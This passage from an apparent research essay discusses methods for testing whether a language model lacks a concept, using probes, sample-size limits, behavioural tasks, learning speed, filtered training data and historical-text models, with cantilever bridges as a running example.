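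A researcher also has to search every layer and the relevant tokens, because a model can compute information in a late layer or move it to another token. As with a search through many features, the best of many results will look better than it is, so she should choose the layer and classifier on validation data and test only that choice.

The sample size also limits what a failure can exclude. With 400 balanced test passages, guessing gives 50% with a standard error of

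$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}=2.5\text{ percentage points}$$

If a probe scores 50% on 400 test passages, its true accuracy could be as high as about 55%. With 10,000 passages, the limit falls to about 51%. If the same probe scores 90% on the comparison model, 400 passages are plenty to show that the models differ, but they wouldn't rule out a faint trace of the concept.

A probe can also fail on particular passages because the model misunderstood them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tries to separate these failures from others by first asking the model, with a few examples in the prompt, whether each email is spam. Its cutoff for what the model "knows" includes cases where the model is highly uncertain, so a stricter cutoff would make a fairer control.

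### Tasks that need the concept

Behavioural tests are necessary because a model might use a concept that no probe has detected. For example, if the model can reliably work out which parts of an unnamed cantilever bridge are in tension, the analyst should distrust the failed probes.

Failing a task also doesn't prove that a model lacks a concept, because the model might not understand the format of the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) checked for this after removing text about hazardous biology from a model's training data. It trained the filtered model and an unfiltered one on the format of a multiple-choice test about hazardous biology, using examples without the hazardous material. The filtered model still did significantly worse on the test, and the paper concluded that the cause was most likely "genuine ignorance".

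Knowing little about a subject is different from lacking the concept of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Yet when they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models generalised the refusals better than an unfiltered model did.

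A model that refuses new medical questions must somehow tell them apart from other questions. The filtered models may have had a coarse concept of medicine and almost no medical knowledge. They may instead have learned to refuse any question with unfamiliar vocabulary, which would look the same in this test. Asking them about an equally unfamiliar subject that isn't medical, such as the parts of a loom, would help distinguish these explanations.

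Asking a model whether it knows something is a poor substitute for examining its internals. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested eight language models in Classical Chinese, English and Japanese on real and fabricated history. Six distinguished the two internally, but none expressed uncertainty in its text in a way that reflected the distinction. The Classical Chinese models hedged more on topics they knew, following the conventions of their training texts.

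### Learning from a few examples

A model that already has a concept may need only a few examples to connect it to a new word or task, while a model without it has to learn the concept first. So if a model learns about cantilever bridges as slowly as it learns about something wholly new, that supports the claim that it lacks the concept.

The filtered protein model began 0.116 behind the unfiltered one on viral proteins and was still 0.063 behind after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning. A filtered model that had first trained on the withheld viral data ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered one. This is roughly what we would expect if the filtered model had something to learn. But fine-tuning on non-viral data also improved the scores, so some of the gain did not come from learning about viruses.

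The same test casts doubt on unlearning, where developers train a finished model to lose a capability. Rathi and Radford note that a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, meant to restore the capability, defeat current unlearning methods. Their filtered models were ten times more robust to this than models treated with a leading unlearning method. When a capability returns that quickly, the simplest explanation is that unlearning mostly blocked its use and left the concepts in place. Training dense probes before and after unlearning would test this directly.

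Learning speed alone can't show whether a model lacks a concept, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing all the relevant data doesn't determine how a model will learn later, and describes a change to a model's weights that slows its learning without affecting what it computes. To account for this, the analyst could invent a type of bridge, describe it in as much detail as the cantilever, and see whether the same model learns one faster than the other, since a general slowdown would affect both.

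### When the training text leaves a subject out

Filtering a concept out of the training data may not produce a model that lacks it, because small amounts of text can be enough to teach a concept. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents with occasional scraps of French, and could still get basic French out of it. Filtering may also cover only some of the training data. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment*, the language model inside a vision-language system still recognised the held-out objects after training, because the filtering applied only to the later image and caption data. If such a system fails to recognise one of these objects in a photograph, the concept may be missing only from the connection between vision and language.

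Historical text excludes later concepts more cleanly, since nobody in 1913 could have written about penicillin. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from before that year. They restricted its instruction training to vocabulary from historical documents, and built a benchmark of 2,344 events that tests both its competence and whether it keeps to the cutoff. The competence test is a positive control, because a model that had learned nothing would also keep to the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) takes a similar approach with pre-modern Chinese texts.

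Published results for filtered and historical models mostly concern behaviour, so the obvious next step is to run dense probes on the models. A probe for penicillin could succeed on the 1913 model by combining existing concepts, because writers had long discussed moulds, bacteria and medicines. To test for this, the analyst could train another probe on descriptions of an invented drug made from a different fungus. If it did equally well, the penicillin result would show only that the model had those component concepts.

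### Coarser, different or unused

"The model lacks the concept" can mean several things, and the probes and tasks together help to tell them apart. These are the results the analyst would expect for cantilever bridges:

| What the model has | Probe: bridges against other text | Probe: cantilevers against other bridges | Tasks that need the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept of a bridge | Fails | Fails | Fails |
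| Only the coarser concept of a bridge | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A concept of cantilevers with other borders | Succeeds | Makes consistent errors | Makes similar errors |
| The usual concept, unused in these tasks | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The filtered medical models may be a case of a coarser concept. The word "computer" illustrates different borders, because in 1913 it usually meant a person who did calculations. A model trained on text from that year might write that a computer needs to eat, which would be wrong under our concept but correct under its own. The six models that distinguished real from invented history without showing it in their writing fit the last row.

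It is hardest to establish that a model draws a concept's borders differently from the analyst, because the difference can produce the same kind of errors as an inaccurate probe. The analyst could train two probes on separate sets of passages and test them on the same 400 passages. If each gets 40 wrong and the errors are random, they should share about four. If they share 35, the model probably groups those passages differently from her labels, although mistakes in the labels would have the same effect. She could check by reading the shared errors to see what they have in common. For instance, they might all describe bridges with a cantilevered footpath attached to the side.

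The claim should be no stronger than the evidence. If a researcher has only a failed SAE search, she can say that one dictionary has no dedicated feature for the concept. If linear probes fail at one layer, she can say that the concept isn't linearly readable there. If several kinds of classifier fail at every layer and the controls work, she can say that she found no usable representation. To say that the model lacks the concept, she would also want evidence that it fails tasks that require the concept and learns the concept no faster than an invented one. Even then, the claim would cover only the definition of the concept that she tested.

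### Concepts without a word

All these tests start from a concept that people can name. Zhang and colleagues cite Hewitt and colleagues (2025), who argue that machines have concepts that have no human word, and Cammarata (2026), who argues that neurons which seem to respond to unrelated things often detect a single coherent pattern. If these arguments are right, a model that fails every test for "cantilever bridge" might still group bridges in a useful way that no engineer has named.

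The claim that a model has a concept people lack is trivially true if any set of inputs counts as a concept, as it does on Zhang and colleagues' definition. It becomes interesting when the inputs have something in common besides activating the same feature. One test would be to show people examples that do and don't activate a feature, without describing it, and ask them to sort new ones. If they learn to sort as the feature does, people can grasp the pattern and just haven't named it. If they can't, the feature may still affect the model's output, which an analyst could test by ablating it. An effect would be evidence that the model has a concept people lack.
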